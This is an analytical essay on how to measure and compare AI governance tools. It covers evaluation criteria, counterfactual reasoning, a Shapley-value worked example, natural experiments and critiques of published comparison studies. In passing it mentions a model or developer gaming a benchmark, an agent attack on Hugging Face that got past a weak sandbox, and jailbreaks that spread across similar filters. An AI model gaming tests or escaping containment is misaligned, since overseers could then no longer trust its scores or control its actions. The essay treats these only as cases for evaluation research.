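After the attack on Hugging Face, a critic could blame the benchmark's impossible tasks, the weak sandbox, or a law that set no standard for either. Judging which tool did worst requires criteria that apply to all three and a way to separate each tool's effect from other causes. Governments have worked on both problems in other fields for decades.

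### Criteria borrowed from policy evaluation

The European Commission evaluates its laws and spending programmes against five criteria: effectiveness (whether a measure meets its objectives), efficiency (whether its costs are proportionate to its benefits), relevance (whether it still answers a need), coherence (whether it fits with other measures) and EU added value (whether it achieves more than member states could alone). The OECD's *Applying Evaluation Criteria Thoughtfully* shares the first four and adds impact and sustainability (how long the benefits last). Academic work on the tools of government also covers equity, how hard a tool is to manage, and its political legitimacy.

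Comparing tools for governing frontier AI requires a few more criteria, because attackers adapt to safeguards, models change within months, and developers hold most of the evidence. The table combines these with the earlier criteria and gives a measurable proxy for each.

| Criterion | Why it matters | Possible proxy |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm averted** | Effectiveness and impact | Serious incidents per million hours of use, compared with an estimate of the rate without the tool |
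| **Reach** | A tool can't help where it doesn't apply | Share of frontier-model use that the tool applies to, including open-weight models and use inside companies |
| **Strength under attack** | Attackers adapt | Share of skilled attacks that succeed, and the hours or money each one takes |
| **Speed** | Models change within months | Days from the discovery of a danger to a change in the model or its use |
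| **Cost** | Efficiency and equity | Money and computing power, plus the share of harmless requests or releases that the tool blocks |
| **Outside verifiability** | Developers hold the evidence | Share of a developer's main safety claims that an outsider has checked |
| **Durability** | Sustainability | Share of rules or safeguards still in force and working after two years |
| **Legitimacy** | People have to live with the decisions | Approval by an elected body, and a working route of appeal |

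All three tools can be compared on how well they withstand attack, although the attackers differ. Users try to get past a filter, a developer or its model can game a benchmark, and a company's lawyers can look for a loophole in a statute. All three can also wrongly restrict people. A filter may refuse a toxicologist's legitimate question, and a law can delay a harmless model. A faulty benchmark can cause the same delay if its score triggers extra safeguards.

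Hours of outside testing could serve as a proxy for verifiability if they are adjusted for how much the testers could see. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes multiplying each hour by factors for the tester's independence and access. The access factor runs from 0.2 for testers who can only send requests to the model to 1.0 for those who can examine its weights. Leaving independence aside, 500 hours of the most restricted testing count the same as 100 hours with full access. Mehta calls the factors placeholders and points out that a heavily tested model isn't always safer.

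In *Improving Regulatory Performance through Ex Post Evaluation*, an essay published by The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Coglianese (2012) recommends measuring the ultimate problem wherever possible. He prefers a single figure for all benefits minus all costs. If the benefits can't be priced, he recommends using the cost per unit of benefit, and if that isn't possible either, the impacts alone.

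Even the impacts are hard to measure for catastrophic AI risks, because catastrophes are so rare. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2% without a law and 1% with it. The chance of a decade with no catastrophe is 82% without the law and 90% with it, so such a decade would be very weak evidence that the law had halved the risk. Evaluators have to study smaller incidents and near misses instead, and argue that these have similar causes to catastrophes.

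### Rules of fairness

A tool's effect is the change that would not have occurred without it, which is how the National Academies' *Decision Making for the Environment* (2005) defines the effect of an environmental programme. Comparing this year with last year is not enough to measure that effect. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025) warns that an outcome can get worse even when a policy works, because it might have got worse still without the policy. The breaches of 2026 happened in SB 53's first year, but models had also become much more capable, so the breaches alone don't show that the law failed.

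A fair comparison judges the three tools on the same harm, over the same period and against the same counterfactual. It would be unfair to compare a filter's record on biological weapons with a law's record on deepfakes, or filters that developers have refined for years with enforcement powers that the Commission has held for four months. The counterfactual is easier to get wrong. An advocate of guardrails might assume that without filters there would be no protection, but that without a law companies would have installed the same filters voluntarily. Each assumption may be defensible for a particular question, but using both in one comparison favours guardrails.

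Evaluators should also compare how the tools work in practice, rather than set an ideal version of one against the actual record of another. A hypothetical licensing law with plenty of expert inspectors looks much better than the guardrails Grok had at New Year 2026, just as a hypothetical filter that never fails looks much better than SB 53 with its $1 million penalty. Someone choosing between future designs can compare two ideals, provided both allow realistically for staffing, mistakes and evasion.

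A fair comparison also considers what each measure was meant to achieve. The OECD's *Understanding the six criteria* tells evaluators to start by checking whether the objectives are clear, realistic and verifiable. SB 53 is largely meant to make developers more transparent, and it could do that without reducing harm, so an evaluator should record the two results separately.

A fair comparison should not credit one tool with another's effects. If a law makes a developer install a filter and the filter stops an attack, crediting the whole benefit to both would count it twice. The Commission's guidelines provide for "fitness checks", which evaluate related measures together to identify synergies and overlaps. The OECD's *Reviewing the Stock of Regulation* likewise recommends reviewing rules as a group when they interact. An evaluator can report the joint effect first and then estimate what each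 tool adds to the others.

Successes are harder to see than failures. A company rarely announces that its lawyers stopped a risky release, and attackers who give up after reading about a filter don't report it. But an evaluator who credits a law for every month without a known incident could never discover that the law had failed. A reasonable compromise is to credit only successes that left evidence, such as a memo or a postponed release date. Regulators could ask developers in confidence which releases they changed in the past year, and request documents from the time that explain why. Failures can also stay hidden, since a user who finds a jailbreak may keep it secret.

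The result can also depend on how widely the evaluator looks. The Commission gives the example of a training scheme that gets its participants into work but leaves total unemployment unchanged, because they take jobs that others would have had. Similarly, a filter might reduce misuse at one company but not overall, if it drives every would-be attacker to an unfiltered open model.

### Why the evidence is unequal

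Guardrails produce the most precise evidence. Anthropic could report one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts because a computer can log every attack. Evidence about laws is mostly counts of activity, such as information requests, published frameworks and fines, which are hard to interpret. The absence of fines from the Commission could mean that every provider complied or that officials failed to catch those that didn't.

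This problem is older than AI. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, cites a study by Rainey and Han Chun that found regulatory agencies are less likely to judge their work by outcomes. In 2005, the National Academies observed that most analysis of environmental policy took place before decisions and relatively little afterwards.

Researchers have measured guardrails better than the other two tools, but that doesn't show that guardrails work better. A failure rate from a bounty programme also doesn't directly measure how much harm a guardrail prevents, since the testers aren't terrorists and a blocked attacker may go elsewhere. Evaluators can compare the three tools on a common scale by following each through the same stages.

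| Stage | Regulation | Benchmark | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Activity** | Officials send requests, order audits and impose fines | Testers run the model and publish scores | The system screens requests or isolates agents |
| **Behaviour** | Developers adopt safeguards they would otherwise have left out | Developers make different decisions because of the score | Attackers fail or give up |
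| **Harm** | Fewer serious incidents than without the law | Fewer serious incidents than without the test | Fewer serious incidents than without the safeguard |

Much of the evidence on guardrails extends to the second stage, while most of the evidence on laws covers only the first. Benchmarks have produced many scores, but only a few well-documented cases, such as OpenAI's handling of Astra, show a score helping to change a decision. Evidence about the last stage is poor for all three tools.

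Incident counts can also be a misleading measure of harm, because they depend on how many incidents companies detect and report. Suppose a reporting law cuts the true number of incidents from 100 a year to 60 but raises the share that companies detect and report from 20% to 60%. Reported incidents then rise from 20 to 36, so the law appears to have made things worse.

Better research designs would help. Coglianese ranks randomised experiments first, then statistical studies of existing data, then closely matched case studies. He thinks governments could use experiments much more. In AI, a regulator that can't audit everything could choose its audits at random. Suppose the large developers have made 80 specific promises in their safety frameworks, and the regulator audits 40 of them, then checks all 80 a year later. If companies had broken four of the audited promises and 12 of the others,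 chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 5% of the time.

That calculation wrongly treats promises by the same company as independent. An audited company might also tighten its other safeguards, so the experiment could understate the benefit of audits. To test a benchmark's influence, a developer could give two review panels files on a model that are identical except that only one includes the score, then compare the panels' decisions. Repeating this many times would show how often the score affects the decision.

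### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe real tools. Let protection be the share of dangerous attempts that the safeguards stop:

protection = coverage × correct activation × safeguard strength

Coverage is the share of attempts aimed at models for which a law or company policy requires protection. Correct activation is the share of those attempts for which the developer has recognised the danger and switched on the right safeguard. Safeguard strength is the share of those remaining attempts that the safeguard stops.

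Each factor starts above zero because companies already have voluntary policies, staff who can spot some dangers without a benchmark, and basic refusal training. Suppose law raises coverage from 0.5 to 0.9, benchmarks raise correct activation from 0.5 to 0.8, and guardrails raise strength from 0.4 to 0.9.

before: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10

after: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648

Together the tools add 0.548, but the law's share of that depends on the order in which they are added. If the law comes first, protection rises from 0.10 to 0.18, a gain of 0.08. If it comes last, protection rises from 0.36 to 0.648, a gain of 0.288. The same law adds more when it comes last because it then extends a stronger, better-aimed safeguard to more models.

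A supporter of the law could therefore quote 0.288 and an opponent 0.08, and both figures would be arithmetically correct. Crediting each of the three tools with the gain it brings when added last gives a total of 0.891, far more than the 0.548 to be divided among them. Crediting each with the gain it brings when added first gives a total of only 0.265.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint gain among the members of a group. Each member's share, now known as the Shapley value, is its average contribution across every possible order in which the members could join. Applied to the three tools, the method averages each tool's contribution over six orders.

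| Tool | Gain if first | Gain if second | Gain if last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Law** | 0.08 | 0.128 after benchmarks; 0.18 after guardrails | 0.288 | 0.174 |
| **Benchmarks** | 0.06 | 0.108 after law; 0.135 after guardrails | 0.243 | 0.1415 |
| **Guardrails** | 0.125 | 0.225 after law; 0.20 after benchmarks | 0.36 | 0.2325 |

Each tool comes first in two of the six orders and last in two, so the calculation for law is

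(2 × 0.08 + 0.128 + 0.18 + 2 × 0.288) / 6 = 0.174

The three values add up to exactly 0.548, so nothing counts twice.

Guardrails rank first only because of the inputs. They multiply strength by 2.25, while law multiplies coverage by 1.8 and benchmarks multiply activation by 1.6. In this kind of formula, the tool with the largest multiple always gets the largest share. If guardrails raised strength only to 0.6, perhaps because the attackers were more skilled, their value would fall to 0.093 and they would rank last, behind law at 0.132 and benchmarks at 0.107.

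What companies would have done without a law matters just as much. If they would have covered 0.8 of the attempts anyway, the law would add only 0.1 to coverage, and its value would fall by three-quarters to 0.0435. Anyone who publishes such a ranking should therefore publish the inputs and explain where they came from.

A Shapley value is useful for dividing credit, but less useful for deciding what to do next. Legislators who already have good benchmarks and guardrails would want to know how much a law would add, which is 0.288 here. If they have neither, a law would add 0.08, and they might do better to fund safeguards first. Calculating a Shapley value also requires knowing the level of protection under all eight combinations of the three tools, most of which nobody can observe.

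### When one cause produces several failures

The example assumes that each tool changes only its own factor, but in practice one mistake can affect all three. Suppose a test fails to reveal that a model below the EU's compute threshold can help with biological weapons. The Commission then has less reason to designate the model, the developer leaves the stronger safeguard off, and nobody tests the filter against that danger.

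Measuring the three rates separately across all attempts and then multiplying them can misstate protection, because the links may fail on the same attempts. At rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the links fail in 10%, 20% and 10% of attempts. Protection is 0.6 if the failures never coincide, since they then affect 40% of attempts, and 0.8 if they coincide as often as possible, since they then affect only 20%. Multiplying the rates gives 0.648, which is correct if the failures are independent.

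Overlap between failures raises protection here because every link has to work, so a second failure in the same attempt does no further damage. With backup barriers, such as those around an AI agent, overlap reduces protection.

An average can also hide the risk of many failures at once. Mehta warns that a jailbreak found at one developer may work on similar systems elsewhere before any company can respond through internal review. Suppose ten developers each have a one-in-ten chance of a serious flaw in their filters in a given month, so that on average one developer's filters are flawed. The chance that all ten are flawed together is one in ten billion if the flaws are independent, but one in ten if all the filters share a design and its flaws. Mehta proposes monitoring the industry as a whole, by analogy with bank regulation after the 2008 crisis, but the analogy isn't evidence of how often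 jailbreaks spread this way.

Multiplying the figures can also overstate protection, because attackers choose their targets. If half of them move to models that no rule covers and the rest behave as before, protection in the worked example falls from 0.648 to 0.324, even though the law, tests and filters haven't changed.

Multiplying factors can also produce a low score when only one factor is low. Mehta proposes a risk score that multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach into other systems, so a highly capable model in a sealed sandbox would score almost zero. Mehta sets a minimum value for reach in capable models because reach can grow quickly once developers connect a model to other systems. The July attack is another reason for a minimum, since a developer may be wrong about how well a sandbox is sealed.

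### Staggered laws as a natural experiment

Researchers can't randomly assign laws to states, but they can sometimes use differences in timing instead. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, New York's law follows on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's audit duty starts on 1 January 2028. Columbia University's *Difference-in-Difference Estimation* describes a standard method for such cases, whose logic goes back to John Snow, an English physician of the 1850s:

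effect = change where the law applies − change where it does not

Suppose that in 2026 serious incidents fell from 10 to 6 per million hours of use in California and from 10 to 8 in New York. The estimated effect of California's law would be a reduction of two. The method assumes that without the law both states would have followed the same trend.

Comparing states doesn't work for frontier AI because a developer usually trains one model, writes one safety framework and applies both everywhere. If California's SB 53 halved the incident rate, incidents would fall from 10 to 5 in New York as well as in California, and the estimated effect would be zero even though the law had changed every developer's behaviour nationwide.

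Comparing developers instead of states is not much easier. The Commission's toolbox describes a study design that compares students who just reached the grade needed for a grant to study abroad with students who just missed it. The equivalent here would compare developers just above and just below SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million. But very few companies train models above 10^26 operations, and perhaps none has revenue close to the threshold. A developer might also delay a training run to avoid being covered by the law, and then the two groups would no longer be alike.

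Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice are a poor comparison group for a similar reason, since they may have been more careful than other developers from the start. The Commission points out the same problem with training courses for unemployed people. Those who choose to take a course may be more motivated than those who don't, so they might have found work anyway.

When a rule covers everyone, the toolbox suggests checking whether the developers it affects most also change the most. An evaluator could score each developer's safety framework from before SB 53 passed, then see whether the weakest ones improved most. The evaluator should use versions from well before January 2026, because companies may have prepared early. Even then, the law might not explain the pattern, because weak frameworks had the most room to improve and the breaches of 2026 gave every developer another reason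 to revise its framework.

If the signatories of the White House accord hire outside auditors on schedule, they will already have had a year of voluntary audits when Illinois's compulsory ones begin. Comparing 2027 with 2028 would then measure only what the legal duty adds to a voluntary audit, and could badly understate the value of auditing itself.

The staggered dates are more useful for narrow questions. From January 2027 developers must report an incident to New York within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days in most cases. If reports to California also start arriving within three days, New York's deadline is the likely cause. Such spillover spoils a comparison of incident rates, but here it is the effect researchers want to measure. Researchers can also compare places where a company has switched on a guardrail, such as X's limits on Grok's images, with places where it hasn't,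 although people who hide their location make the difference look smaller.

For broader questions, matched case studies may be the best available design. OpenAI's decisions about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and Astra in August involved the same state law, SB 53, and a cyber threshold in the same framework. OpenAI was much more cautious in August, and a change in the law can't explain the difference because there wasn't one. Astra's stronger test results or the attack on Hugging Face might explain it, and internal documents could help to show how much each mattered.

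The OECD recommends that governments decide, when they make a regulation, what data they will need to evaluate it. Illinois still has a year before its audits begin. During 2027 it could record how many specific promises each developer has made, how many it has broken and how quickly it responds to a new danger. If officials don't start until 2028, they will have to reconstruct the earlier figures from the developers' own records.

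## What existing comparisons have found

Researchers who compare AI governance tools have mostly rated documents, surveyed experts or checked what companies publish. These methods are easier than measuring harm, but a tool can do well on any of them without preventing it.

### Ten instruments on one scale

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, rated ten governance instruments as Strong, Partial or None on several dimensions. They chose instruments of different types, including a law (the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems), a benchmark (HELM Safety, from Stanford University) and a corporate toolkit (Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox). They worked from published documents. The paper describes eight dimensions, but its table has only seven. These are the ratings for four of the instruments:

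| | EU AI Act, high-risk rules | HELM Safety | Corporate toolkit | Digital Trust Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | Partial | None | Partial | Partial |
| **Measurement** | Partial | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| **Assurance** | Strong | Partial | None | Strong |
| **Lifecycle** | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| **Market signal** | Partial | None | None | Strong |
| **Credibility** | Strong | Partial | Partial | Strong |
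| **Legitimacy** | Partial | None | None | Partial |

The paper gives no totals, but if Strong is worth two points and Partial one, the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss certification mark, gets 11 out of 14. The EU's rules get 10, and the benchmark and the toolkit get 5 each. The label's lead over the EU's rules depends on one row, the market signal, which concerns whether buyers can recognise a trustworthy product. Without that row, the label ties at 9 out of 12 with the EU's rules and three other instruments, including a UNESCO recommendation that no authority can enforce.

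Market signals are central to the paper's argument that AI needs independent certification, but they are weak evidence of whether a tool prevents harm.

The ratings also describe rules as written. In July 2026, the EU's high-risk rules received a Strong rating for covering a system's whole lifecycle, although they had never applied to any company and the EU postponed them that month.

The study also doesn't compare all three ways of governing AI. Microsoft's toolkit helps developers assess their models but doesn't block a harmful request or isolate an agent, so none of the study's three instruments is a guardrail. HELM Safety's designers built it to measure models, not to govern them, so its low ratings don't make it a bad benchmark. Papakonstantinou and colleagues likewise think most of the instruments do their intended jobs competently.

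Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, mapped 32 instruments by features such as whether they are binding, whether they use a compute threshold and how they are enforced. He found that none sets a measurable limit on damage to the wider economy, for example through job losses, and proposed a formula for such a limit. Each paper therefore found that existing instruments lack what it proposes. Both findings may be correct, but a researcher who compared the instruments on other features would have found other gaps.

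### What 24 countries have in place

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how well prepared 24 countries are for the risks of frontier AI. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and the report's contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which develop AI.

The researchers looked for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They used the answers to grade each country from S (the highest) to D on 22 indicators, grouped into six dimensions. They treated an S or an A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements".

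| Dimension | Share of grades that were S or A |
|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% |
| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 44% |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% |
| Verification and compliance | 36% |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% |

Only six countries had an S or an A for incident reporting, and only five had one for deployment controls, which include approval requirements and powers to suspend a system.

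This method is more demanding than rating documents alone, because adopting a rule didn't count as implementing it. As proof of implementation, the researchers wanted records of actions since January 2024, such as penalties or emergency exercises.

The bar for a good grade can still be low. A country can get an A for its laws if somebody has submitted an AI bill to the legislature and a regulator has held one meeting about a particular AI product. An S requires, among other things, a penalty, ban or other decision about a specific product, so a country whose regulator has never had cause to act can't get one.

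The grades are also not fully independent, because a single EU regulation can raise the grades of three of the 24 countries: France, Germany and Italy. A "No" means only that the researchers found no evidence, so governments that publish little may look less prepared than they are.

The indicators cover laws, benchmarks and deployment controls, but they don't measure how well each tool works. More than half of the countries had an S or an A for their laws, compared with five of 24 for deployment controls. This means only that governments have passed or proposed rules more often than they have set up ways to control deployment. A developer in a country with a low grade may still run excellent filters, and the grades don't show whether harm is less common in countries with high ones.

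### What experts expected in 2024

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues surveyed 76 experts in August 2024 for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). The experts rated how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public safety such as biological weapons, and discrimination. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

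Support for reporting safety incidents and sharing security information ranged from 70% to 91%, depending on the risk. It ranged from 70% to 86% for risk assessments before release, and from 62% to 87% for outside audits before release. Support for filtering inputs and outputs, the main guardrail on hosted models, ranged from 51% to 84%.

These percentages show how many experts expected a benefit, but how large a benefit they expected is unknown. For example, a measure that 90% of experts thought would cut a risk by 1% would rank above one that 60% thought would halve it.

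The survey also can't separate the value of a law from the value of a filter. Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that every measure was "legally required, well-executed, and overseen by a competent regulator", so experts who rated filters were rating filters backed by a good law. This assumption focused the experts on the measures themselves, but it excluded the enforcement problems that have mattered most in practice. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that it may have made the results too optimistic.

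Few people who build AI systems took part in the survey by Uuk and colleagues. The researchers invited 303 experts, of whom about 52 worked in industry. Only six of the industry experts completed the survey, or about 12%, compared with about 27% of academics. Three of the six people who ran the study worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation.

The experts answered before California passed SB 53 and Anthropic published its classifier tests, so their answers don't reflect either development. The measures they most often called technically infeasible were identity checks (9%) and "unlearning" (8%), in which a developer tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Developers now use identity checks, but the doubts about unlearning have held up better because it has proved easy to reverse with retraining.

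### A hiring law that nobody can score

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent audit for racial and gender bias. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 published audits (5%) and 13 notices to applicants (3%).

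These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets any of these conditions.

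The compliance rate is unknown because the students had no way to find out how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. The study calls this situation "null compliance". If 20 employers used such a tool, the 18 published audits would mean that 90% had complied with the duty to publish. If 300 did, the figure would be 6%. Some employers may also have sent notices by email or put an audit where nobody could find it.

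The audits' results are just as hard to interpret. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 0.75, and American regulators traditionally treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. Local Law 144 doesn't ban a tool with a bad ratio, but publishing one could lead to a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more than the fine for not publishing, which is at most $1,500 a day.

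The share of employers that publish audits doesn't show whether the law worked. An employer with no published audit might have dropped a biased tool rather than have it audited, which would help applicants. And every employer could publish an audit and go on using the same tool.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found 116 public audits by early November 2024. They searched for all such audits, whereas the students checked a set group of employers, so the difference between 18 and 116 isn't evidence that compliance improved.

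In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and reviewed compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The audit is better evidence of a problem than the 5% figure because it concerns the regulator's own work, but it doesn't show whether hiring became more or less fair.

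### Promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises to the Biden administration, which most of the companies had made in 2023. The researchers turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

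The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons for keeping its security measures secret. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. Some of the companies also do little model development, so they have few weights to protect.

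The high scores should be read as cautiously as the low ones. Every indicator is worth one point, so supporting education about AI counts as much as having a programme to detect insider threats. None of the 30 indicators covers whether a company can contain its agents during tests. OpenAI's score of 83% therefore didn't indicate the risk of an attack like the one on Hugging Face in 2026, and the attack doesn't prove that the score was wrong.

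Wang and colleagues also can't tell what the promises changed. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic might have tested their models for dangerous abilities even if they hadn't signed anything. The researchers recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed what they did.

### Where the results agree and clash

None of these studies measures the effects of regulation, benchmarks and guardrails on the same harm. The ratings of instruments and countries mostly record what governments and companies have set up, the survey records predictions, and the compliance studies record what companies disclosed. None estimates how much harm would have occurred without the tool being studied.

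Comparing their numbers directly can be badly misleading. Companies scored 53% on voluntary commitments, while only 5% of employers published an audit that a law requires. This gap doesn't show that voluntary measures work better, because all 16 companies had signed the commitments, while an unknown number of the 391 employers had no duty to publish anything.

The two studies also treat missing evidence differently. Wang and colleagues give a company no credit when they find no document, while *Null Compliance* does not count a missing document as a breach. Either approach is defensible if the researchers explain it, as both teams do. New York's employers would score 5% under Wang and colleagues' rule. The zeros that 11 companies received for protecting their weights would not show, under the more cautious rule in *Null Compliance*, that those companies had failed to protect them.

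The studies agree most on how little outsiders can check. The experts very strongly supported incident reporting, but the World Internet Conference found well-developed arrangements for it in only a quarter of the countries. The White House commitments included no system for monitoring whether companies kept them. These findings are good evidence that outside checks are scarce. They are weaker evidence that such checks work, since people who design these assessments probably include incident reporting because experts already recommend it.

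The experts' optimism about audits seems to clash with New York's experience partly because the two involve different kinds of audit. The experts had in mind an auditor who tests a model before release, with proper access and a competent regulator in charge. New York's auditors usually can't see the inner workings or training data, because employers lease the software from other companies, and the city acts mainly on complaints. New York's record therefore shows the risks of badly designed audit laws, but it doesn't refute the experts' view of well-designed ones.

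Illinois will avoid part of New York's problem when its audits of frontier developers begin in 2028. Its law uses training compute and revenue to decide who needs an audit, so a company can't avoid one by describing its decisions differently. A missing report from a large developer would be strong evidence of a breach, but a published report will be harder to interpret because the auditor checks a framework that the developer wrote.
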